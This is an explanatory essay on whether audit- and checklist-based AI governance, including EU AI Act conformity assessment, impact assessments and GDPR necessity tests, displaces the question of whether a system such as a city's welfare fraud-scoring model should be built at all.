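# Compliance and the question of whether to build: does AI governance by audit and checklist crowd out "should this exist at all?"

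## Whether to build a system and whether it passes its tests

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, contracts and company procedures through which people try to control how AI systems are made and used. In much of it, lawmakers and standards bodies write requirements, developers document how their systems meet them, and an auditor, a regulator or often the developer itself checks the documentation against the requirements. Critics say this process covers only how developers build a system, not whether they should build it. Some also say the checking crowds that question out.

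Take a city whose welfare office receives more applications than its staff can read closely. A vendor proposes software that scores every application and flags those most likely to contain errors or fraud, so that investigators can start there. (Amsterdam built a model of this kind and later cancelled it.) Some of the questions before the city council are about having such software at all:

- Do wrong payments cost enough to justify scoring everyone who applies?
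- Would more caseworkers or a clearer application form do the job better?
- May a city treat people as suspects because they resemble other people in a database?
- Have the applicants had any say?

Other questions take the software as settled and are about its quality:

- How often does it flag honest applicants, and does it flag some groups more than others?
- Can a caseworker see the reasons for a flag and overrule it?
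- Are the training data accurate, and does the vendor keep logs?

The threshold question is whether anyone should build or use a proposed system at all, with "no" as a real option. Answers about quality bear on it, since a council that learns that half the flags are wrong has a good reason to reject the system. But the council can get good answers to every question about quality and sign the contract without ever discussing whether it wants to score its poorest residents.

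### What each instrument can conclude

An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria, and ideally the auditor is independent of it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reserve the word for an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. A company's own staff can qualify if they work separately from the engineers. An auditor judges whether the city's software meets the criteria, but the definition doesn't specify what those criteria must be, so an auditor could in principle require the city to have shown that it needed the software. But after collecting 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, government, law firms and consultancies, Birhane and colleagues judged it fairly uncommon for AI audits to lead to redesigns, recalls, bans or other concrete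 changes.

A conformity assessment is the procedure, often a self-check, that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, limits the term to whether a high-risk system fulfils one particular set of requirements. It also defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, so the provider supplies the purpose used in the assessment. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including welfare eligibility, the provider carries out the check alone (European Commission, *Article 43*). It verifies its own quality management system and compares its own technical documentation with the requirements (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*), and can then conclude that the software may go on the market.

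Harmonised standards make that conclusion easier to reach. These are European technical standards, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. The Commission has ordered standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none on whether a system should exist.

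An impact assessment is a written study of a system's likely effects on people, usually made before the system is used, though usage of the term varies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) separates a risk assessment before launch from an impact evaluation afterwards, while the international standard on the subject, from ISO (2025), recommends repeating the assessment throughout a system's life. Of all these instruments, the impact assessment comes closest to addressing whether to build a system at all, because its author can conclude that the likely harm is too great to go ahead. However, there may be no obligation to act on that conclusion.

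Documentation is the record of a system's data, design choices, tests and operation. The other instruments depend on this record, which an outsider can later use to reach a conclusion but which is not a conclusion itself.

### From principles to audits

Between about 2016 and 2019, AI governance consisted largely of statements of principle. The media scholar Luke Munn, whose critique is the subject of Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, points to more than 80 lists from governments, companies, research groups and professional societies, most of them vague and many without any means of enforcement. Auditing looked like the remedy. An outside check by ProPublica journalists had already found racial bias in 2016 in COMPAS, a tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote auditability into its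 ethics guidelines in 2019 (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021) then described a structured process for comparing an organisation's behaviour with its principles, and *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) reports the belief that only audits can assure compliance with such principles. Munn also wants better auditing, along with harder thinking before anyone deploys a system.

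Legislation followed the voluntary initiatives and was modelled on product safety law. Since 1985, under the New Approach, European product legislation has set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Ombudsman summarises. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) interpreted the proposed AI Act as reinforcing the earlier voluntary initiatives. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The first standard to support it, on quality management, was published in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation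 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Much of the European system is therefore not yet in operation, so evidence about its effects has to come from people preparing for it or from older and smaller schemes elsewhere.

### Three claims inside one complaint

The complaint about crowding out contains three claims, and one can accept any of them and reject the others. The first, absence, is that people working under audit and checklist regimes never have to ask whether a system should be built. The second, displacement, is that these regimes make people ask that question less than they did before. The third, legitimation, is that passing the tests makes a doubtful system look approved.

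Absence is the easiest claim to test, because most of the evidence is text. A reader can check whether a law, standard or toolkit requires somebody to decide whether to go ahead. Outright bans on certain uses are evidence against absence, as is a legal test of necessity and proportionality, which requires an authority to show that it needs a measure for a legitimate aim and that the gain justifies the intrusion. A form on which every branch ends in "proceed" or "proceed with safeguards" is evidence for absence. But practice can differ from the text. Officials may treat a compulsory necessity test as one more box to fill in, and a team may drop a project halfway through a form that doesn't include that option.

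Defenders of auditing can also accept that auditors don't ask whether a system should be built, but deny that this is a fault. A building inspector isn't at fault for not asking whether the town needs another hotel, because that is the planning committee's job. On this view, the omission matters only if AI has no equivalent of the planning committee.

Showing that audits displaced the question of whether to build a system requires a baseline from before the audits. The limited record from that period gives the claim little support. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) analysed seven prominent statements on AI ethics, issued between December 2015 and May 2018 by bodies such as OpenAI, the industry-backed Partnership on AI and Axon, a supplier of police equipment. The statements dealt with appropriate design and implementation, and none offered not building as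 an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups helped to draft, came closest, with a line that companies should "consider not deploying" a system whose risks to rights were too high or impossible to mitigate. If the question was already missing from these documents in 2018, later audit rules cannot have removed it from them. More likely, people turned the principles into checklists, which then omitted the question too. Still, seven public statements are weak evidence of what managers were deciding in private, which is where displacement would have to happen.

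Those private decisions have left few records. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that researchers have mostly studied systems already in use and have seen little of the earlier choice to pursue them. Even good records would be hard to interpret. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a city considered ten AI projects in 2018 and turned down three, then considered forty in 2026 and turned down six. Refusals doubled while the refusal rate halved, from 30% to 15%. Neither change would show the effect of audits, because software may have become cheaper over those years and politicians keener on it. Staff who know that a strict assessment lies ahead may also stop proposing their worst ideas, in which case the rate falls because the rules are working. Better evidence would come from similar organisations that came under the rules at different times, from experiments,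 or from practitioners who remember a discussion that paperwork has since replaced. Cases where an assessment led to a refusal would be evidence against displacement.

Scholars offer some testimony on both sides. In Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale admits to having spent too long on narrowly legal questions, as in a 2016 talk on reforming how Uber rates and deactivates its drivers, and too little on "whether these tools should be developed and deployed at all". In his case, legal questions crowded out the question of whether to build well before the present rules existed. But in the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, which Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* had shared by December 2019, Pasquale calls work on improving systems and work on whether to use them "largely complementary". He argues that researchers who exposed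 errors had made the public warier, and that opponents had slowed deployment enough to leave time for repairs. He did expect later conflicts, for instance over adding more minority faces to facial recognition databases. The essay also quotes the scholars Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who ask "Which systems really deserve to be built?" Among academics, at least, attention to whether systems should be built seems to have grown in the same years as calls for audits.

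Whether a check legitimates a system depends on how its audience reacts. The benefits claimed for the standards include trust and market acceptance, according to the European Commission's FAQ, and "societal acceptance of AI systems", according to ISO. Acceptance is reasonable when people doubted a system's safety and the check resolved their doubt. It is a problem when they doubted the system's purpose, as when a council member asks why the city is scoring welfare applicants at all and receives a bias audit in reply. Greene and colleagues argue that vetting lends legitimacy even when the people consulted can change very little, citing Axon's ethics board, which had no veto over the company's plans. However, they analyzed documents and did not measure what anyone came to believe. Researchers could test the effect directly by describing the same system to two groups, mentioning the certificate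 to only one, and comparing what the groups think of the system's purpose. Audits that make a system look worse, as ProPublica's did with COMPAS, count against the claim that vetting lends legitimacy.

The three claims also call for different remedies. If absence is the only problem, lawmakers can add a step for deciding whether to build the system. If the problem is displacement, adding that step might do harm, because it would be one more form to complete. Legitimation could persist even where somebody does ask whether to build, if the public cannot tell which check a certificate refers to.

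### What counts as asking

Testing any of this requires a rule for what counts as asking whether to build a system at all. The rule has to cover timing, because someone must ask before contracts, data collection and reputations make it too hard to stop. For the city, that means before the tender, or at the latest before a pilot. Chappidi and Singh note that a fairness evaluation late in development may not reveal or fix a problem that began with how the team first formulated its task.

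Refusal must also be a possible outcome, and someone involved must have the power to choose it. Axon's board lacks that power. An advisory panel can still contribute to a real review if it advises a body that can stop the project, and does so early enough. The number of refusals is a poor guide to whether a real review took place, because a council that is free to decline the software may debate it and still decide to buy it. A council may also drop the software only because the vendor raised the price, without asking whether it should have the software at all. Chappidi and Singh found that organisations drop projects for many such reasons unconnected with ethics.

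Rejecting a system also means different things at different stages. Chappidi and Singh use *non-development* for an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and *abandonment* for a decision to stop building or using one. Abandonment therefore covers both a city that tests its welfare model and never deploys it and a city that withdraws the model after years of use. The first city wastes the money it has spent but may have affected only the people in a pilot, whereas the second acts after real applicants have faced investigations. The AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean keeping a system that is already in the supply chain off the market, while "recall" includes taking one out of service. None of its 68 definitions covers a decision not to build, as one would expect in a law about products. Of these decisions, not building costs the least and is the hardest to study,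 since there is no system to examine and often no announcement. Chappidi and Singh treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. Not building can also be a mistake, as when a city turns down software that would have found underpaid families.

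## The argument that a system can pass every test and still be wrong to build

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this argument most plainly, through satire. Its writers pose as academics auditing a system that kills old people and turns them into food. The invented company behind it, Logan-Nolan Industries, first paid the families of elderly volunteers, then automated the search when volunteers ran short. An algorithm looks through social media and phone records for people with few social ties, a vision system picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company invites the researchers to make the system fair, accountable and transparent, three standards then common in discussions of algorithms.

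To check fairness, the auditors test the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, sorted into 30 groups by race and gender. It selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, which the auditors call bias. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and the rates then range from 41.2% to 56.9%. The gap between the most and least selected groups shrinks from 44 percentage points to 16, but the rate for those white men stays at 44.6%. The system becomes fairer only by selecting more of everybody else, and the simple average across the 30 groups rises from 9% to 50%.

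The proposal also applies the other two standards, accountability and transparency. A person caught by a drone has ten seconds to object and can then speak to a human operator. Relatives have thirty days to appeal, and the company offers them another old person at a discount because it cannot restore the dead. The drone lists the variables and scores behind each selection, and a public website lets people try the model on their own photographs. Real auditors also recommend appeals, human review, explanations and outside access.

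All these measures check whether a company that selects people for this purpose does so evenly, hears their objections and explains itself, but not whether it should be selecting people at all. Fairness of this kind compares groups with one another, so the company could meet it equally well by killing nobody, half of each group or everybody. People who write criteria for a design generally take its purpose as given, unless one of the criteria is about the purpose.

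That exception limits what the satire proves. An auditor who applied the criterion "the system must not kill people" would have failed the mulching system. Keyes and colleagues have therefore shown that one popular set of criteria is incomplete, but not that no audit could address whether to build. They also chose a purpose that every reader rejects and that the law already forbids. The satire offers no way to settle disputed cases, such as whether a city should score its welfare applicants.

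*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, applies the same joke to pluralistic alignment, which is research on making language models reflect the differing values of different communities. Its fictional company surveys 32 communities about whom they would like to mulch and trains a model to match. The company measures success by how close the model's rate of selecting a group is to the rate the community prefers, and it reports gaps of at most four percentage points. Models that pass get a certificate, although the benchmark of 4,000 scenarios "does not measure moral correctness". The company throws out complaints and replaces them with machine-generated survey answers. It treats refusing to deploy as out of scope because other researchers have covered it.

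One of the jokes complicates the argument. If a community didn't want anyone mulched, a model that matched its values would select nobody, which the company says it never wants. A method for fitting a system to people's values could therefore produce a "no", if the vendor allowed it. Hong and colleagues limit their serious claim in a footnote, where they say they don't think all alignment work is evil but doubt that treating values as a technical problem is enough if the resulting systems still do harm.

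### Starting from the technology

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers on fair machine learning had tended to simplify problems by focusing on the algorithm and leaving out the society in which people use it. They describe five traps that result. In one, the solutionism trap, people overlook the possibility that the best answer to a problem involves no technology. Someone who starts from a model can keep improving it without ever comparing it with having no model. For instance, a fairness study of a city's fraud scores would not include a clearer application form among the options.

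A wider comparison can favour spending the money elsewhere. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) models an agency that wants to find the neediest people but can look closely at only some of the population. The agency can improve its predictions or look closely at more people. The study's measure of each option is the share of the neediest whom the agency finds.

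Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population, can examine 20% of the population, and has a model that explains a quarter of the variation in need (an R² of 0.25). Their formula, which assumes that need and prediction errors follow normal distributions, implies that the agency would find about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising R² to 0.45 would increase that to about 54%, while doubling the number of people examined instead would increase it to about 69%. Examining more people is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as improving the model. Records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers supported the general result. But the analysis assumes that wrongly flagging someone does no harm, which is reasonable for offers of help but not for fraud investigations. Improving prediction should also come first in some cases, such as when the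 agency can so far predict almost nothing.

Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argue that fixing systems draws attention away from whether they should exist. They say researchers seized on measurable forms of fairness, which narrowed what ethicists, lawyers and journalists thought to discuss. A successful fix can also do harm. A facial recognition system may work badly on women of colour because its training data contain few of them. Powles and Nissenbaum argue that designers who add the missing faces have let themselves be co-opted. The system would do better in a bias audit, but it would also make these women easier to track.

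According to a summary by cApStAn, a translation company, they want accountability mechanisms that are external to companies and open to citizens, and a permanent option to stop systems that do serious social harm, so they don't object to outside checks as such. They claim that testing displaces the question of whether to build a system. The logical point about criteria can't establish this, because a team could apply a fairness test that takes the purpose as given and still argue about the purpose every week.

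### A presumption against predicting people

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue for rejecting a whole class of systems by default. Predictive optimisation is using machine learning to predict a person's future and deciding about that person on the prediction. COMPAS, the reoffending tool in US courts, qualifies. Software that maps where crime is likely does not, because the police use it to make decisions about places, and neither does software that applies hand-written eligibility rules. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples, chose eight with serious consequences, and looked for seven flaws in each:

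- A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
- The data measure something other than what the user cares about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime but have records of whom the police arrested.
- The training data cover the wrong people. A lender knows who repaid only among those who got a loan.
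- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Technical fixes can't remove unequal treatment. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that carries the same meaning for both will generally produce more false alarms in one of them.
- Proper appeals take staff time, which uses up the savings that made automation attractive.
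- People adapt to the model. Under a proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after the transplant, patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance, so patients had less reason to look after their kidneys.

Wang and colleagues report evidence of every flaw in every system. For 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of published research. They conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that no one should use it without first showing how their system avoids the flaws.

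In the abstract of the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues write instead that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". That describes their argument better, because they test the developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. On this account, these systems are illegitimate because they fail their tests, unlike the mulching system, which passes its tests and is still wrong. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to whole institutions, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, because an official could dismiss those as somebody else's responsibility. Their remedy is a checklist of 27 questions to address before deployment. Bad answers mean the project should stop, so a checklist can leave open whether a project goes ahead.

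The argument's weak point is its generalisation from eight systems to the whole class. Wang and colleagues picked the eight for their severity and reach, and they justify the generalisation by arguing that the flaws arise from modelling steps that all such systems share. There is some evidence against this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. It also cites a study of Wisconsin's school dropout prediction system that suggested weak or no effects. A presumption against building such systems can accommodate both results, because a developer with a trial like Georgia State's has met the burden of proof. But the university had to run the programme to get that evidence, so a rule that demanded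 proof before any use would have prevented the trial.

### Systems that cannot do what their sellers claim

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term Impossible AI for systems that claim to do something no system could do, building on earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. Common examples are software that claims to read criminality, sexuality or emotion from a face. Criminality isn't a human trait, so there is nothing to detect. Sexuality is real, but facial features don't reveal it, and people don't express emotions uniformly. Sharma warns that when officials discuss emotion recognition only in terms of bias, they risk legitimising its premise. A vendor could equalise the error rates across groups, and the product would still not work for anyone.

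These cases also provide a reply to the argument, because auditors can test whether a system measures what its seller says it measures. Social scientists call this validity. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat it as a prerequisite for fairness, since predicting the wrong thing fairly has little value. They criticise checklist questions about whether the team has done everything necessary before release, because that wording makes deployment the default. They propose asking instead whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all.

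Their example is a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Coston and colleagues would first have the team write down what it would ask an oracle, such as whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. One outcome is whether somebody reports the family again within six months, but people report poor families and families of colour more often regardless of the real risk. Another is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years, but the records show this only for families that the agency investigated, and an investigation may itself change what happens. The team also considers whether each input has a plausible link to harm, how the families in the data differ from those in future calls, and what the agency expects to gain. A team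 that answers honestly may find that it has no usable measure of what it wants to predict, which would give it a documented reason to stop before building anything.

So tests can sometimes bear on whether to build a system. Coston and colleagues have only sketched their procedure and have not tried it on practitioners, but its questions are ordinary ones in social science. Companies have also stopped selling products that failed tests. Epic, a large US health technology company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) An outside study in 2021 measured 0.63, as Wang and colleagues recount, and Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after further press coverage. Liu and colleagues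 add that, in the same study, the tool missed 67% of sepsis patients and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Other sepsis systems have done better, so the result was evidence against Epic's product, not against predicting sepsis in general.

The reply gives a reason to reject a system that fails a validity test. When a system passes, the council knows only that it works, and a mulching system that identified lonely old people with perfect accuracy would be worse than one that guessed. Coston and colleagues themselves stress that a validity review alone can't justify using an algorithm. Their procedure catches Impossible AI and many of the flaws on Wang and colleagues' list, but it doesn't address objections to a system's purpose.

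### Comparison with human decision-makers

Rejecting a system leaves the decision to a person, often an overworked official with prejudices of their own. Amsterdam's manual process for choosing which welfare applicants to investigate, for example, was biased. Defenders of statistical rules have a century of evidence that people predict badly. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, begins with the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored 1,000 Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Burgess's rule was correct for 86% of the men it predicted would keep to their parole and 51% of those it predicted would violate it. On the same two measures, one prison psychiatrist managed 85% and 30% and another managed 80% and 51%, and they marked some cases as uncertain.

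The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in a 1954 book, and later reviews supported his conclusion. One covered 136 predictions and found mechanical rules clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Another covered 48 predictions and found statistical methods ahead in 52% and clinicians ahead in 10%.

Recht thinks the result is solid but almost true by definition. Suppose 100 welfare applicants have identical files and 30 of them have made errors. Each forecast is a probability of error, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for no error. Forecasting 0.3 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the lowest possible for a single number. Forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25. A caseworker who sees only the same files cannot tell the applicants apart, so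 the best forecast is the group's error rate. Past records supply that rate as long as the future resembles the past. The best forecast may differ under other scoring rules, but it still depends only on the error rate.

Once everyone agrees to judge decisions by their average score, on fixed data and with a short list of possible outcomes, a statistical rule can hardly lose. Recht calls this metrical determinism. As in the mulching audit, somebody has already decided that the job is to predict. Recht lists problems that the average score leaves out, including experts losing their skills by deferring to software and rules becoming outdated as the population changes.

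This evidence shows that it is a mistake to reject a system for its errors without counting those of the people it would replace. It also weakens the presumption against predictive optimisation, but less than it first appears, because Burgess's rule was a sum that a clerk could do on paper, and Wang and colleagues themselves recommend simple formulas, which they say often match machine learning in accuracy. They also suggest options besides choosing between human and machine, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. None of this helps when the purpose is the problem, since nobody would accept mulching because the algorithm chose people more accurately than a committee.

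### Who owes a justification

In a free society people may open restaurants, publish novels and write software without first proving that anyone needs them. Requiring everyone to justify what they build would give officials a veto over new products, which they would at least sometimes use badly. This is a good argument against putting the burden of proof on all AI developers.

Wang and colleagues mostly accept it. They think power over other people needs justifying, and that how much justification it needs depends on the case. A travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday and sends them offers meets the definition of predictive optimisation, but they find little wrong with it because the stakes are low. They require more justification from governments than from private firms, and more when a decision is severe, when it imposes a burden such as detention, or when people can't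 go elsewhere. A private firm may still need to justify its power. The companies behind US admissions tests are private, for example, and most applicants have no way around them. Welfare applicants can't take their claims elsewhere either. An appeal to liberty might conceivably justify the use of paid volunteers in the mulching story, but not the use of drones.

Developers may also complain that refusing an untested system is arbitrary, and whether they are right depends on the objection. If a council believes it is wrong to treat people as suspects because they resemble other people, it needs to give reasons the public can dispute, but no pilot study would settle the question. An objection that the system won't work is a factual claim and needs evidence. Claims that a system can't possibly work are the most open to the developers' complaint. Sharma concedes that many researchers, companies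 and members of the public see the difficulties of emotion recognition as "a hurdle, not a wall", and that people's views on whether predictive policing works are linked to their politics. The EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but Sharma doesn't try to settle which systems are impossible.

The council often has to vote with little evidence either way. Buying the software is then as arbitrary as refusing it, and the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Wang and colleagues complain that civil society groups have so far had to show harm, one system at a time. They would instead make developers and the agencies that use these systems show that the systems do no harm. That seems right for a fraud model, where a mistaken purchase sends investigators to innocent people's homes. It is harder to defend for software that looks for families who are owed money, because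 a mistaken refusal leaves those families without the money.

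## What laws, standards and toolkits ask

Several of the laws, standards and toolkits that bear on the city's proposed welfare software would make somebody consider whether the city should have it at all. This is evidence against the absence claim, that nobody under audit and checklist regimes has to ask whether to build a system. The documents differ in who decides, how early the decision comes, and whether anyone has to obey a "no".

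### Uses that the EU has banned

In Article 5 of the AI Act, EU legislators answered the threshold question themselves for a short list of uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the list now has nine entries:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or security cameras indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
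- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- deducing certain protected characteristics from biometric data
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Good test results don't exempt a system on this list. For example, a company can't get software that reads pupils' emotions into EU classrooms by equalising its error rates.

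Some of the bans are narrower than these short descriptions suggest. The ban on crime prediction covers forecasts based solely on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on facts about a crime. Social scoring is illegal only if the score leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to what the person did or happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A city might break that rule by scoring welfare applicants on their shopping habits, but probably wouldn't if it used only its own payment records. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment.

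Live facial recognition has its own procedure, because legislators left exceptions for purposes such as finding abducted people. Before using it, police must complete an impact assessment and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, who must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, they can start first and apply within 24 hours. This is one of the few places where the Act has an outsider decide whether each use should go ahead at all.

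None of the nine bans forbids a company to build a system. They apply to selling systems, putting them into service and using them.

The bans are also harder to extend than the list of high-risk uses, which are legal subject to conditions. The European Commission can add high-risk uses itself, within limits, but only new legislation can add a ban. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of both lists, sets two conditions for reopening the bans. A practice not already banned must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must leave a gap. At a consultation meeting in May 2025, most member states saw no need for a change, mainly because the bans had applied for only three months. One suggested banning AI systems meant to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing law probably covered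 the risk and put the idea aside for monitoring.

### The nudifier ban and the postponed checks

Little more than a year after that meeting, legislators added a ban anyway, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. The ban targets "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported the change on the ground that existing rules dealt mainly with how such images spread on platforms. The European Parliament passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial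 intelligence* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The same law postponed the duties on high-risk systems. For listed uses such as welfare eligibility, they moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late, national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly. As a public authority, the city has until August 2030 to comply if it starts using its welfare model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design.

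Legislators banned nudifiers outright while the system for checking other uses was still unfinished, and they didn't need auditors or harmonised standards to do it. The Act's reliance on conformity assessment evidently didn't stop them from considering whether a product should be on the market. But hardly anyone defends nudifiers, so they were an easier case than a welfare fraud model, which many officials would defend.

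Even this ban is partly about how developers build their systems. A company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden images, however well it works. A general image generator that could make them falls under the ban only if users can foreseeably and reproducibly get such images without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators listed possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. An engineer at a general-purpose AI company will therefore treat the ban mostly as one more safety requirement. The legislators also stated that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate such images.

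The digital rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), accused the Commission of reopening the Act instead of supporting its implementation, and criticised the new bans as "very rushed". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also criticises the changes, calling them "more cosmetic than real" and saying Brussels only gave itself more time.

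### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Legislators wrote in the preamble to the EU AI Act that classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful under other EU or national law, so listing a use does not endorse it. But the three main checks on high-risk systems do little to make anyone decide whether a particular system should exist.

Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". This could keep a system off the market, because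 a provider that can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level is not allowed to sell it. However, the provider itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes much of what the city council might want to discuss. If the model flags too many single mothers, that risk is covered because engineers can work on it. But the provider can reasonably leave out of the file the objection that a city shouldn't treat all its welfare applicants as suspects, because no redesign would answer it short of abandoning the scores.

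Article 27 deals with the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A private employer that buys software to sort job applications has no such duty. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things the assessment must contain:

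- how the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people are likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer doesn't have to explain why it needs the system or what alternatives it considered. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products already on sale, but doesn't need that authority's approval. In similar cases, the deployer may also reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A city official who finds serious risks while filling in the form could still advise the council to drop the project, but Article 27 itself doesn't require the council to respond.

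Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, attributes this to the Act's origins. The Act is mainly a product safety law, and the European Parliament won the fundamental rights assessment as a compromise because the Commission's proposal had protected those rights inadequately. Mantelero says the Act accepts some side effects in return for the future benefits of innovation, which he considers unsurprising in a first law on a new technology. He adds that checking risks in advance can keep harmful applications from reaching the market.

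The conformity assessment under Article 43 is the last step before sale. If self-checking proves ineffective, the European Commission may later bring in outside assessors for the listed uses that providers check themselves. This would make the check more independent, but the assessors would apply the same requirements, and a system can meet all of them without anyone needing it.

### Necessity under data protection law

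The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes much closer to the question of whether to build, and it applies to companies as well as governments. Article 35 requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation must describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess the risks, and list the measures against them. It must also assess whether the processing is necessary for those purposes and proportionate to them.

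For the city, necessity means asking whether it could find wrong payments less intrusively, for instance with random checks or a clearer application form, and proportionality means asking whether the money saved justifies scoring every applicant. Both were on the list of questions about having the software at all. The assessment also comes early enough to inform the decision to build. Training a model on old welfare files is itself a use of personal data, so the city should do the assessment before anyone builds the model, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act applies only before first use.

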